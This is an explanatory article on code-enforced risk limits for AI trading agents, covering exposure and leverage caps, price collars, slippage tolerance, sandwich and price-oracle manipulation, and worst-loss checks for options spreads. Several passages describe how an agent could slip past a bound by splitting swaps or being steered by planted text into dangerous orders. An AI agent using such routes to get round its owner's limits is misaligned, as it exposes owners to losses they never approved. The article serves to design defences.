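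The weak point is m, an assumption the code can't enforce. Individual shares sometimes fall by far more than 10% in a day. At m = 30%, the original settings allow a loss of $21,500. At m = 100%, the formula gives $70,500, but the account can't lose more than the $40,000 it contains. An owner might look up the worst one-day fall of each permitted instrument and set m higher, since a future fall could be worse. Restricting the agent to broad index funds justifies a smaller m than letting it trade newly created cryptocurrencies.

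Official guidance lists factors for setting limits but gives no formula. The SEC expects brokers to base each customer's limit on their business, finances and trading patterns, document the decision, and keep checking that the limit still fits. *Resilience of Trading Systems* adds risk tolerance and the firm's experience with algorithmic trading. For newly deployed algorithms, the European Commission recommends closer monitoring and cautious limits on positions, the size and number of orders, and the number of instruments and markets. The same approach suits a new agent, whose owner can start with a low V and raise it after reviewing which orders the code refused.

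### When prices move without an order

A loss halt can take effect too late. Suppose the halt is set at $1,000 and the account holds $20,000 in shares of one company. The company announces bad results overnight and its shares open 12% lower, so the loss is already $2,400 at the first price of the morning. Checking prices more often helps with a gradual decline, but here there was no earlier price that could have triggered the halt. If the account had already lost almost $1,000 before the jump, the total loss could have approached $1,000 + 12% × $20,000 = $3,400. In general, the loss is bounded by the threshold plus the product of gross exposure and the percentage jump, so a loss halt should be combined with a cap on exposure.

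Code that sells when the loss reaches the threshold has the same problem, because it can only sell at the new price. In the study by Naja and colleagues, 97.5% of gross losses stayed within the stop levels the agents had declared when opening their positions, and the rest went beyond them. Most of those trades were simulated, so the share of losses beyond the stops could be larger in real markets.

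Builders disagree about whether the code should sell an agent's positions when the daily loss limit is reached. Agentic Trading closes every position at that point without consulting the agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends halting the agent without selling, mainly because many agents selling the same share at once could push its price down further. For a single account, selling ends the exposure but may lock in an unusually bad price, while halting leaves the account exposed until a person decides what to do.

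Leverage also changes without any order. Suppose an account has $10,000 of its own capital and has borrowed another $10,000 to hold $20,000 in shares, so its leverage is 2. If the shares fall 20%, they are worth $16,000. The debt is still $10,000, so the capital is down to $6,000 and leverage has risen to 2.67. In general, when prices fall by a fraction f, leverage rises from λ to

λ(1 − f) / (1 − λf)

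A pre-trade check with a cap of 2 would not have prevented this, because it runs only when the agent submits an order. The owner needs either a cap well below the leverage they could tolerate or separate code that monitors the account continuously. The unlevered account's leverage can't exceed 1 however far prices fall.

### Letting the agent reduce its risk

Sales need their own rule because a leverage cap applied to every order can block sales that would reduce leverage. In the same account, leverage is 2.67 and the cap is 2. If the agent sold $2,000 of shares to pay off part of the debt, leverage would fall to $14,000 / $6,000 = 2.33. Code that refuses every order leaving leverage above 2 would refuse this sale and accept only sales of $4,000 or more.

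Other caps cause similar problems. A limit of $2,500 per order stops an agent from selling a $6,000 position in one order, and a message limit can stop it from cancelling an order. FIA says that message limits should never block a cancellation, and that even a kill switch may let through orders that reduce risk. Raven-Agent's drawdown halt blocks only new positions, and Agentic Trading can disable new positions across its platform while still letting agents close existing ones.

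The exemption should cover an order only if it brings the position closer to zero without going past it. An agent that holds 100 shares and sells 300 ends up short 200, so the code must not treat that order as a reduction. The code must also count open orders. If the agent holds 100 shares and places two orders to sell 100 each, either order alone would only close the position, but if both fill, the account is short 100.

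The exemption slightly weakens the daily-loss bound, because the agent can keep selling after it reaches the volume cap V. But it can only sell what it holds, and it can't buy more after that. In the $40,000 account, these extra sales would cost at most 1% of about $40,000, or $400.

Closing a position does not always lower the risk of the whole account. If an account is long $5,000 of one stock and short $5,000 of a similar one, selling the first reduces gross exposure but leaves the account fully exposed to a rise in the second. A rule that treats closing a position as reducing risk therefore works best for accounts that hold only long positions. For options, the code has to calculate the worst possible loss on all the remaining positions.

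### Margin or notional?

When a trader borrows to take a position, the broker or exchange requires some of the trader's own money as collateral, called margin. A position with a notional value of $5,000 at 10 times leverage uses $500 of margin. A cap can apply to either the notional value or the margin.

Agentic Trading switched from capping margin to capping notional, mainly because the loss on a position is the percentage move times the notional, whatever the leverage. With a margin cap of $500, an agent could hold $1,500 at 3 times leverage or $5,000 at 10 times. A 5% fall would cost it $75 in the first case and $250 in the second, so the agent could raise the possible loss just by choosing higher leverage. The margin cap also wrongly refused some orders that added to an existing position, because those orders did not state any leverage.

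There are reasons to cap margin instead of notional value. FIA's recommendations for brokers mention position or margin limits, and brokers have good reason to care about margin because they may bear the loss if a customer can't pay. A cap on notional value also treats $5,000 of short-term government bonds the same as $5,000 of a volatile cryptocurrency. A cap on required margin takes some account of risk, because an exchange that sets its own margin requirements usually requires more for the riskier instrument.

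The disagreement therefore depends largely on who sets the margin. Margin is informative if the exchange sets it according to risk. But if it is just the notional divided by the leverage the agent chose, the agent can shrink it by choosing higher leverage, so a cap on margin is a poor safeguard. For an owner who wants to know how much a given fall in price would cost, notional is the better basis for a cap, with a lower cap for riskier instruments.

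### Should caps restrain trading style?

Agentic Trading also removed its caps on order size and orders per hour. According to its documentation, these caps enforced a trading style rather than protecting solvency, and they blocked legitimate trades. The exposure cap already limits order size, and a daily order limit (50 by default) stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. Within those limits, the agent decides the size and timing of its trades.

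The argument about order size is right about the maximum loss. If total exposure can't exceed $2,500, a single purchase can't either. A smaller cap per order mainly slows the agent down. With a $500 cap, it needs five orders to build a $2,500 position, and a person or a monitoring program may notice the mistake after the second.

The argument about frequency is weaker, because frequent trading can itself use up the capital. By default, the platform limits total exposure to 25% of the account, or $2,500 of $10,000. An agent that uses all 50 orders to buy or sell that amount each time trades $125,000 in a day. If each trade cost 1%, it would lose $1,250, although the 5% loss halt should stop it at around $500. At half of the 0.09% round-trip fee in Hygentra's study, the same 50 trades would cost about $56. High trading costs therefore turn frequency from a matter of style into a threat to solvency.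 A cap on volume deals with this more directly than a cap on orders per hour, because it limits the costs without dictating when the agent may trade.

Regulators and trade bodies also call for a limit on how many times a strategy can run. *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms to have the system disable a strategy that reaches the limit until a designated member of staff switches it back on. FIA recommends a similar limit but wants the trading firm to set it, since the right number depends on the strategy. This limit stops an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake even when each order and the day's total look normal.

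A cap labelled a solvency limit can be too loose to protect solvency. Agentic Trading lets an agent's designer raise the exposure cap to 25 times the account's capital if maximum leverage is set to 25. At that exposure, a 4% move against the account wipes it out.

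## How do price and slippage limits work?

The bound on an account's daily loss depends on c, the cost of trading as a fraction of the amount traded. The earlier example assumed that c was 1%, but size caps don't enforce that. An agent that trades $50,000 in a day loses $500 if c is 1% and $4,000 if it is 8%. Code can hold c down with a price limit, which blocks any trade priced too far from a reference price.

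### Orders on an order book

A stock exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy or sell a share and how many shares they want to trade at each price. The highest buy price is the bid, the lowest sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A trader who places a *market order* accepts whatever prices are available, while one who places a *limit order* sets the worst price they will accept.

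The difference matters most when the book is thin, meaning that few shares are available near the best price. Suppose these are the only offers to sell company C:

| Asking price | Shares | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 40 | $800 |
| $20.30 | 30 | $1,409 |
| $22.00 | 30 | $2,069 |
| $26.00 | 20 | $2,589 |

The agent sees a price of $20 and sends a market order for 120 shares. The code calculates a notional of $2,400, which is under the $2,500 cap, and lets the order through. The order takes every offer in the table and costs $2,589, an average of $21.58 a share. The slippage is $189, or 7.9%, which puts the purchase over the cap.

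A limit order at $20.40 would have bought 70 shares for $1,409 and left the other 50 unbought. The SEC's investor bulletin *Understanding Order Types*, updated in August 2026, describes the same trade-off. A market order generally executes immediately but doesn't guarantee a price, while a limit order guarantees the price but may never execute.

A price collar limits the price of every order, whatever limit price the model chose. With a collar of 2% around the $20 quote, the code refuses any order to buy above $20.40. A market order has no limit price to check, so the code must either refuse it or convert it into a limit order at the edge of the collar. The code can then calculate the notional from the worst possible price, 120 × $20.40 = $2,448, so the size cap holds whatever orders are in the book.

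Exchanges have collars too, but they are often too wide for a small account. MIAX (2023) describes one that rejects a limit order priced too far beyond the best quote. 24X, a US stock exchange, sets the distance at 10% for shares up to $25, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchange Shields Traders from Wild Price Blunders in All Sessions*. That would let an agent pay up to $22 for company C. An options exchange's 2019 rule filing, published by GovInfo, describes a collar for market orders that holds back the rest of an order once its next fill would be too far outside the spread.

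Options need tighter collars than this because their spreads are often wide. Cboe's *Market Order NBBO Width Protection for Simple Orders* gives the example of an option with a bid of $1 and an ask of $4. The exchange rejects a market order only when the spread is wider than the midpoint price and is at least $5. The spread here is $3, so the exchange accepts the order, and the buyer may pay $4 for an option with a midpoint of $2.50. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* recommends that brokers check agents' orders against the quoted spread and reject market orders where the spread is wide. It found that 3 of the 26 systems it scored enforced a check on spread and liquidity outside the model.

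### The minimum-output rule

Many crypto exchanges have no order book. On Uniswap, for example, a trader swaps one token for another from a pool that holds both, and a formula sets the price from the amounts in the pool. Uniswap's *Swaps* explains how a trader can attach a minimum output to the transaction. If the swap would return less, the transaction fails and the swap does not happen. Raydium, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, uses the same rule. The trader's software usually calculates the minimum from a quote:

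minimum output = quote × (1 − tolerance)

Uniswap also supports a deadline, after which a pending swap fails. Without one, a swap could wait for hours and then execute when the minimum no longer reflects the market.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, and 500 ETH. The starting price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. In a constant-product pool, the two amounts multiplied together must stay the same after every swap, ignoring fees. If an agent puts in d USDC, it therefore receives

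500 × d / (1,000,000 + d) ETH

A swap of 100,000 USDC returns 45.45 ETH, but would have returned 50 ETH at the starting price. The 9.1% shortfall is *price impact*, the change in price the swap causes by using up ETH in the pool. The quote already includes price impact, so a 0.5% tolerance sets the minimum at 45.23 ETH and allows the swap.

Now suppose the owner measures the bound from the starting price and sets it at 2%. The swap must then return at least 0.98 × d / 2,000 ETH, which is possible only if

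d ≤ 1,000,000 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 20,400 USDC

The 0.5% tolerance allows a swap about five times as large as the largest one the 2% bound allows, even though its percentage is a quarter of the size. The choice of reference price therefore matters as much as the percentage. An owner can use both a tolerance measured from the quote, which covers only changes between the quote and the trade, and a bound measured from the market price, which also covers the price impact.

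The agent can get around the 2% bound if the code reads a new starting price from the pool before each swap. Five swaps of 20,000 USDC in a row would each pass, because the average price of each is at most 2% above the pool's price just before it. Together they return the same 45.45 ETH as one swap of 100,000 USDC. If the code instead keeps 2,000 USDC as its reference price, it refuses the second swap, which would cost about 2,122 USDC per ETH.

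### A $50 million swap within its tolerance

On 12 March 2026, a user swapped $50.4 million for about $36,000 worth of AAVE tokens, and the order's slippage limit worked as designed. The user placed the order on the website of Aave, a lending platform, which passed it to an exchange service called CoW Swap. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reports that CoW Swap's software had rejected quotes worth $5 to $6 million because of an outdated technical limit. The only quote left was for about 329 AAVE, and the software set the order's limit price from that quote.

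The tolerance was 1.21%, according to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*. Applied to a quote of 329 AAVE, this gives a minimum of about 325, and the user received 327, so the swap was within the limit. Rekt puts the quote at under 140 AAVE, in which case the swap was also within the limit. In Crypto Valley Journal's *Aave user swaps $50 million in USDT into $36,000*, an Aave engineer says the core issue was the accepted quote, not slippage.

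AAVE was trading at roughly $111.52, so the money was worth about 452,000 AAVE. A 2% limit measured from that price would have required at least 443,000 AAVE and blocked the swap. The website warned of a 99.9% price impact, but the user ticked a box to proceed. Aave has since announced a default block on swaps with a price impact above 25%, which users can switch off in the settings. An agent's owner would have to prevent the agent from changing that setting.

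### How other traders profit from the tolerance

Many blockchains show pending transactions publicly before they take effect. In a sandwich attack, another trader sees a pending swap, buys the same token first, lets the swap go through at the higher price, and immediately sells. *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) points out that the attack fails if the victim's output would drop below the minimum, because the victim's swap doesn't go through. The tolerance therefore limits how far the attacker can push the price.

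For the swap of 100,000 USDC in the example pool, the most an attacker could make, ignoring fees, is as follows:

| Tolerance | Least the agent may receive | Attacker buys first with | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45.23 ETH | 2,629 USDC | 550 USDC |
| 1% | 45.00 ETH | 5,278 USDC | 1,099 USDC |
| 5% | 43.18 ETH | 27,216 USDC | 5,473 USDC |

*Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) finds that, even with fees included, an attacker usually profits most by using up the whole slippage tolerance, unless the tolerance is so wide that profit peaks before the attacker reaches the limit. The study also finds that attacks are most profitable in pools with little money, which are typical of newly created tokens, and may lose money in large pools.

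Some services hide pending swaps from the public, but this protection is incomplete. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for sandwich attacks on supposedly protected transactions on six blockchains over the three years to June 2026. It found 28.0 million on Solana, which earned the attackers $345.2 million after fees, or about $12 per attack. It found 30,607 on Ethereum, with a total profit of about $255,000, and none on Arbitrum or Monad. The figures cover both human and software traders, but count only attackers with at least 100 detected sandwiches, so they may miss occasional attackers.

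Hiding the swap also doesn't help if an attacker can guess it. On the Base blockchain, Heimbach and colleagues found attacks that didn't require seeing the pending swap because the victims' behaviour was highly predictable. An agent that buys the same token at the same time every day could be attacked the same way.

*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined networks built on top of Ethereum that hide pending transactions from the public. It found that the median pattern resembling a sandwich attack lost money after costs, and concluded that most of these patterns aren't genuine attacks. Heimbach and colleagues, who filtered out bots that rarely show the pattern, found that attackers made only $2,416 in total on Base, one of these networks. The risk on such networks therefore looks much lower than on Solana.

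The risk of a sandwich attack also depends on how a swap is routed. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (2026) compares services that route swaps to pools and finds negligible sandwiching on CoW Swap, which settles orders in batches. But CoW Swap also handled the $50 million order, and The Block cites reports that a bot made about $9.9 million by sandwiching it. CoW Swap said the transaction may have leaked from a private channel. A tight minimum output still protects the agent if a transaction leaks, as long as it is based on a sound quote.

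### Which reference price?

An attacker can also move the price before the agent asks for a quote. Suppose the attacker puts 100,000 USDC into the example pool, raising the price from 2,000 to 2,420 USDC per ETH. A swap of 20,000 USDC now returns 8.12 ETH instead of 9.80. The swap passes the 0.5% tolerance because the quote already includes the manipulation. It also passes the 2% bound if the code reads the starting price from the pool. If the code gets the 2,000 USDC price from another source, it requires at least 9.80 ETH and refuses the swap.

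A stale reference price can cause a limit to allow overpriced purchases and block sales at the market price. Suppose company C's stock last traded at $20, but after bad news the bid is $17.00 and the ask is $17.10. A 2% collar around the last trade lets the agent buy at up to $20.40, far above the market. It also blocks a sale at $17, which is below the collar's lower limit of $19.60. The code should therefore refuse new purchases when the reference price is too old, as Raven-Agent does with stale data.

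The four common sources of a reference price have different weaknesses:

| Reference | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last trade | A price that somebody actually paid | May be old, or come from one tiny trade |
| Midpoint of bid and ask | Reflects current offers | Means little when the spread is wide, and small orders can move it in a thin market |
| Time-averaged price | A brief jump has little effect | Lags behind real changes |
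| Independent feed | One pool or the agent's own trades can't easily move it | Can be delayed or wrong |

The right averaging period depends on the market. US stock exchanges use the average trade price of the past five minutes to set market-wide price bands, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. On a blockchain, prices change with each block of transactions, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. A ten-minute average on Ethereum covers 50 blocks, so doubling the price for one block raises the average by only 2%.

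Even so, an attacker may be able to move the average cheaply. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes a single-block attack that costs less than the well-known multi-block attack. Uniswap warns that someone who controls two consecutive blocks can move the price in the first and restore it in the second, paying little more than the pool's fees. RareSkills' *What exactly is “price” in Uniswap?* adds that averages are weakest when the pool is small or the period is short.

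A longer averaging period makes the average harder to manipulate but slower to reflect real price changes. If ETH drops suddenly from $2,000 to $1,800 and stays there, a ten-minute average is still $1,960 two minutes later. A rule that forbids selling more than 2% below the average would block sales at $1,800 for about eight minutes after the drop.

An independent feed avoids the lag if it updates quickly, but it can also be wrong. On 10 March 2026, two days before the $50 million swap, a feed on Aave valued a token called wstETH at about 1.19 ETH while the market ratio was about 1.23, according to Rekt's *Aave*. As a result, Aave's software treated some borrowers' collateral as too small and sold it. Dune puts the sales at roughly $27 million across 34 accounts. An error of about 3% was enough to trigger the sales because these borrowers were highly leveraged.

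Comparing two sources would have caught this error. For example, the code can refuse a trade if the feed and the market quote differ by more than 1%, or it can base the limit for each purchase on the lower price and the limit for each sale on the higher one. An attacker would then have to manipulate both sources, although a fault in either could block legitimate trades. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* found that none of the 26 systems it covered cross-checked market data outside the model.

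### When a tight bound traps the agent

A price limit can prevent an agent from leaving a falling market. Suppose it holds 100 shares of company A, priced at $50, and the collar forbids selling more than 2% below that, or under $49. Bad news pushes the bid to $47, so the code blocks the sale, even though it can't predict whether the price will recover. Blocking the sale costs the account $700 if the price then falls to $40, and saves it $300 if the price returns to $50.

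The SEC's bulletin gives a similar warning about stop-limit orders, which turn into limit orders when the price reaches a trigger. The limit prevents a sale at an unexpectedly low price, but it may also prevent any sale.

Some builders have decided against a limit for this reason. Zellic's *No slippage limit set in Uniswap swap*, a security audit finding, recommended a minimum output for swaps that the ZetaChain network uses to pay transaction fees. The developers declined because a failed swap would abort the transaction that needed the fee, and they planned to monitor the pools instead. After the $50 million swap, CoW Swap's developers objected more generally, and CryptoPotato's *What Happens When You Ignore Slippage?* quotes them as saying that preventing trades "can lead to terrible outcomes in some situations". That is a good reason to allow an urgent sale at a poor price, but it hardly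 justifies a purchase with no price limit, since an agent can usually choose not to buy.

An owner can therefore set a wider bound for orders that reduce risk, such as 2% for purchases and 10% for sales that only shrink a position. These sales still need a fixed limit, because an attacker who tricks the agent into selling a $2,500 position could take up to about $250 at 10%, compared with $50 at 2%. The wider bound also raises the daily-loss bound. If the agent buys $25,000 and sells $25,000 in a day, slippage could cost it about $3,000, compared with about $1,000 if both bounds were 2%.

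Another option is to start with a tight bound and loosen it in steps. The EDGX exchange adopted a version of this in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Cboe EDGX Adds Safeguard Against Wild Stock Price Swings*. When the spread is wide, the exchange pauses certain orders, displays them at a benchmark price, and then moves to worse prices in steps of at most three seconds. FX News Group's *Cboe Options to introduce wide market protection* explains that the price never goes beyond the order's own limit. An agent's code could try to sell at 2% below the reference, then 4%, and so on up to 10%. It would sell at the worst price only if the better ones failed, but each step would lose time in a fast crash.

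On blockchains, the code can also adjust the tolerance to each trade. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) compared an algorithm that does this with the tolerance Uniswap suggested at the time. For trades of $100, Uniswap's setting caused 253 failed trades in one pool and 79 in another, while the algorithm caused none in the first pool and three in the second. No trade of that size was attacked under either setting. Attackers pay fees on their own trades, so a small trade can often have a wider tolerance without becoming worth attacking.

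The owner can also cap the agent's position at the amount it could sell again within its price limit. In the example pool, an agent can sell at most about 10.2 ETH in one swap before the price it receives falls more than 2% below the starting price. If it holds 45 ETH, it can't sell everything within that limit unless other traders restore the price between sales. A 10% limit would allow about 55.6 ETH in one swap, enough to sell the whole position. A cap based on the size of the pool works only while the pool stays that large. If other people withdraw their money during a crash, the pool may shrink within hours and leave the agent with more than it can sell within its limit.

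## How can the worst loss of an order be computed before it is sent?

The bound on an account's daily loss relied on m, an assumed worst fall in prices, and covered only accounts that buy shares with their own cash. Options need a different calculation because an order that brings in $100 can lose $9,900 or more. When all the options in an order expire on the same day, code can calculate the worst loss at expiry across every possible share price without assuming a value for m.

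### Calls, puts and spreads

A *call* gives its buyer the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price (the *strike*) until an expiry date. A *put* gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at the strike. The buyer pays a premium and can let the option lapse, so they can't lose more than the premium. The seller keeps the premium but has to trade at the strike if the buyer demands it.

Someone who sells a put with a strike of $100 must pay $100 a share even if the shares have become worthless. With a premium of $1 a share, the seller can lose up to $99 a share, or $9,900 per contract. Someone who sells a call with the same strike and premium has no maximum loss, because the share price has no maximum. At a share price of $300, the loss is $19,900 per contract. TradeStation's *Special Statement for Uncovered Options Writers*, a broker's risk warning, describes the potential loss as "unlimited".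 Losses on short sales of shares have no maximum either, but a short sale is an open bet on a fall, which an ordinary check on the direction of a trade can detect.

An option seller can limit the loss by buying another option on the same shares, which turns the position into a *spread*. A sold option is *uncovered* if the seller has neither such an option nor the shares or cash needed to meet the obligation.

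### Why a size cap misses the difference

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* gives the example of an agent that sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95, for a net credit of $1.00 a share. If the shares collapse, the account has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so it loses $5 a share minus the $1 credit, or $400 per contract. With the same credit but no $95 put, it could lose $9,900 per contract, about 25 times as much.

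The real credit would also be higher, because the account would not pay for the $95 put. If that put costs $0.80 a share, the account collects $1.80 a share and can lose up to $9,820.

A cap on the number of contracts doesn't distinguish the two orders, since each sells one put. A cap on notional can even block the safer order and allow the more dangerous one. Suppose the shares trade at $102, so each option controls $10,200 of stock. If the code adds up both legs (the individual options in an order), the spread has a notional of $20,400 and the single put has $10,200. A cap of $15,000 would block the order that risks $400 and allow the one that risks $9,900. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* therefore recommends limiting the maximum loss of the whole position and having code outside the model compute that loss from all the legs before the trade.

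A cap on margin doesn't solve the problem either. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, sets the minimum margin for a sold stock option at the option's market value plus 20% of the value of the shares, with a reduction if the share price is on the safe side of the strike. For the single put at $1.00, that comes to $100 + $2,040 − $200 = $1,940, about a fifth of the possible loss. The margin is enough to cover the loss from a large move in the share price, but not from a collapse.

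### The calculation

Let p be the share price at expiry. A call with strike K is then worth max(p − K, 0) per share, and a put is worth max(K − p, 0). Let r be the order's total credit per share, which is negative if the order costs money. For each leg i, let nᵢ be the number of contracts, positive if the agent buys and negative if it sells, and let vᵢ(p) be the option's value per share. Ignoring fees, the profit at expiry is

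profit(p) = 100 × [r + Σ nᵢ vᵢ(p)]

The value of each option is a straight line on either side of its strike. The total is therefore made of straight segments that meet at the strikes, and the lowest point of a straight segment is always at one of its ends. This means that the code needs to check only a few prices:

1. Calculate the profit at a share price of zero and at every strike.
2. Add up nᵢ over the calls alone. Above the highest strike, every put is worthless and every call gains a dollar for each dollar the shares rise, so this sum gives the slope.
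3. If the sum is negative, the loss is unbounded, so refuse the order.
4. Otherwise, take the lowest profit from step 1. If it is negative, its size is the worst loss, and the code refuses the order if that exceeds the owner's cap.

The table applies this to both versions of the put example and to a matching pair of call orders that also bring in $1.00 a share. It includes a few more prices than the code needs, for comparison.

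| Order | Profit at $0 | At $95 | At $100 | At $105 | Change per extra dollar above $105 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell $100 put, buy $95 put | −$400 | −$400 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $400 |
| Sell $100 put only | −$9,900 | −$400 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $9,900 |
| Sell $100 call, buy $105 call | $100 | $100 | $100 | −$400 | $0 | $400 |
| Sell $100 call only | $100 | $100 | $100 | −$400 | −$100 | Unbounded |

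At the prices in the table, the two put orders give different results only at zero, and the two call orders give the same results throughout and differ only in slope. A check of the strikes alone would miss both dangerous orders.

Brokers already use a shorter version that checks only the strikes. Their rules listed particular strategies by name until FINRA proposed a general definition of a spread in the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change Relating to FINRA Rule 4210* (2012). Under the current rule, the broker works out what the options would be worth with the underlying price at each strike, adds up the gains and losses, and takes the largest loss. Checking the strikes is enough because the rule applies only to spreads in which the calls bought match the calls sold in amount, and the puts bought match the puts sold. Once the price is below the lowest strike or above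 the highest, further moves add as much to one side as to the other, so the total stays the same. An agent can submit any combination of legs, so its code also needs the checks at zero and above the highest strike.

For example, suppose an agent buys one call with a $100 strike and sells two with a $105 strike, for no net cost. The loss is unbounded because the net number of calls is 1 − 2 = −1, even though the order contains a protective leg and makes $500 if the shares finish at $105. If they finish at $150, the account loses $4,000.

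The broker's calculation also leaves out premiums. Cboe's *Margin Manual* (2021), a guide from an options exchange, gives the example of a customer who sells a put with a strike of 430 for $780 and buys one with a strike of 425 for $640. The customer can lose up to $500 before premiums, but has to deposit only $360 because the $140 net credit covers the rest. A cap on an agent's losses should use the $360 figure.

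The credit is known in advance only if the order sets a minimum. If the put spread in the first example fills at $0.60 instead of $1.00, the worst loss is $440. The code should therefore require a limit price for the whole spread and use that price as r.

### Options that expire on different days

The calculation assumes a single share price at expiry, so it can fail badly if the legs expire on different days. In another of Cboe's examples, a customer buys a March call for $500 and sells a June call with the same strike for $800. If the code ignores the dates, the two calls cancel out at every price and the order looks like a guaranteed profit of $300. But the March call expires first and leaves the June call uncovered for three months. Cboe therefore treats the legs as separate positions and requires $2,800 of margin.

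Even two complete spreads can lose more than the calculation suggests. Cboe describes a position that can lose $5,000 on puts if the shares fall below $60, or $5,000 on calls if they rise above $90, before premiums. If all the options expire in June, only one of these losses can happen. If the puts expire in June and the calls in July, the shares could be below $60 at the first expiry and above $90 at the second, and the position would lose $10,000. Cboe warns that the result for such a position may be a "point in time analysis only".

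An owner can avoid the problem by requiring every leg of an order to expire on the same day. If the agent needs to combine expiry dates, the code can calculate the worst loss separately for each date and add the results. For Cboe's position this gives $10,000. But the code will then refuse some safe orders, such as selling a June call and buying a July call with the same strike, because it counts the June call as uncovered.

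The July call protects the seller if it is American-style, which means its holder can exercise it at any time. A European-style call can be exercised only at expiry, so if the buyer of the June call demands shares, the seller may have to sell the July call in the market. Cboe warns that the price may not cover the loss.

### When only half of a spread exists

A spread limits the loss only while the account holds both legs. If the agent sends the legs as separate orders, the market may fill the sale and not the purchase. The account then holds an uncovered put, even though the calculation for the whole spread was correct.

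*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* recommends that brokers calculate the worst loss of the whole order and of each leg alone, and refuse the order if any result is unbounded or above the account's cap. Suppose the cap is $500 and an order sells a $100 put for $1.80 and buys a $95 put for $0.80. The worst loss is $400 for the whole spread and $80 for the bought put, both under the cap. The sold put alone could lose $9,820, so the code refuses the order.

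Testing each leg separately is very safe but very restrictive. Taken literally, the test blocks every spread that contains a sold call, because a sold call on its own has an unbounded loss. The same study recommends letting agents trade spreads with a limited loss, which conflicts with the test unless it has exceptions.

It makes sense to apply that test when one leg can fill without the other, and to rely on the whole-spread test when the broker executes both legs together. One agent in the study submits each spread as a single order with several legs, so if the market fills only six of ten spreads, the account holds six complete spreads and no uncovered leg. The study treats the time between the two trades as an unsolved problem for brokers that execute the legs separately.

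One workaround is to buy the protective option first and sell the other only once the purchase is confirmed. If the sale then fails, the account holds a put that can lose $80. But the price of the second option may move in the meantime, so the agent may get a worse credit or be unable to sell it.

The agent can also remove the protective leg later. Suppose the account holds the complete spread and the agent sells the $95 put. The sale reduces a position, so a rule that exempts such orders from the limits would allow it, even though the worst loss rises from $400 to almost $9,900. The code therefore needs to calculate the worst loss of everything the account would hold after the trade, not just the new order. It would then refuse this sale but allow the agent to buy back the $100 put first, or to close both legs in one order.

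Open orders need the same caution as under a position cap. The code should assume that every open sale fills, and it should count the cost of open purchases but not the protection they would provide. Otherwise the code could let an agent sell another put because of an open order to buy a protective put at a price nobody will accept.

Shares can also protect a sold option. An account that owns 100 shares can sell one call against them, because it can deliver them if the price rises. In the calculation, the shares count as a leg with a slope of +1 at every price, which offsets the −1 from the call. The code has to stop the agent from selling the shares while the call is open, or from selling a second call against them.

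### When options turn into shares

*Options Overview For Investors*, from the industry education body OIC, explains that when a buyer exercises an option, a seller may be *assigned*, which means the seller must carry out the trade. If the agent sold the option, the account can then end up with shares that the agent never ordered.

Suppose the put spread expires on a Friday with the shares at $97. The buyer of the $100 put exercises it, so the account pays $10,000 for shares worth $9,700. The $95 put expires worthless. After the $100 credit, the loss is $200, within the $400 limit. But the account now owns 100 shares with no put protecting them. If they open at $80 on Monday, the total loss is $1,900.

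The worst-loss calculation was correct for the options, but it doesn't cover losses after expiry. An owner can have code close every option spread before its last trading session ends, though this means paying the bid-ask spread again. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* also recommends tighter limits near expiry.

American-style options can be assigned before they expire. The $95 put still limits the loss, because the agent can exercise it to sell the shares. But an account with $3,000 in cash would have to borrow $7,000 to buy those shares, which could break its leverage limit without any new order. The code can prepare for this by adding up what the account would pay if every sold put were assigned at once. Five sold puts with a strike of $100 could require $50,000, even if each is part of a spread that risks only $400.

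### Accounts limited to defined risk

A broker can also restrict an agent's account to *defined-risk* positions, which have a finite maximum loss. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* recommends this as the default for agents. Uncovered selling would require a separate approval that the agent couldn't obtain through any of its tools. US brokers must already approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading, based on the customer's experience and finances. The paper argues that an agent should have its own approval level, because a broker can't judge the software placing the orders by the customer's experience.

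A defined-risk rule also needs a cap in dollars, because a defined loss can still be large. The single $100 put has a finite worst loss of $9,900, so a rule that refused only unbounded losses would allow it. Brokers often let a customer sell such a put if the account sets aside $10,000 in cash to buy the shares. The cash ensures that the customer can pay, but it does not reduce the possible loss.

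The right cap depends on why the owner wants the trade. Someone who is happy to buy the shares at $100 might reasonably sell the put, since owning the shares carries almost the same risk. A $500 cap would block that trade along with mistaken ones. The owner could set a separate, higher cap for puts backed by cash and keep $500 for everything else.

The total worst loss across all positions also needs a limit. Twenty spreads that each risk $400 can lose $8,000 together, and if they are all on similar companies, one bad day could cause most of that loss. Adding up the worst losses for different companies overstates the risk when some positions would gain as others lose, but it requires no assumption about how the companies' share prices move together.

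Brokers have much of the software needed to compute an order's worst loss. Interactive Brokers' *US Options Margin* describes an extra requirement for some spreads, equal to 102% of their net maximum market loss, so the broker must already calculate that loss. But only 4 of the 22 systems in the study that could place orders computed a maximum loss and enforced it before the trade.

### Why check the order instead of the text?

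A filter on what the agent reads looks for signs of an attack, such as a hidden instruction, a false figure or a fake source. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* argues that this can't be the main defence for options, because text with none of these signs can still lead to a dangerous order. A true headline about a company's earnings might lead an agent to buy a spread with a known maximum loss, or to sell an uncovered call, which has no maximum loss. Neither filtering nor fact-checking the headline can block only the dangerous order, because the headline is the same and accurate in both cases.

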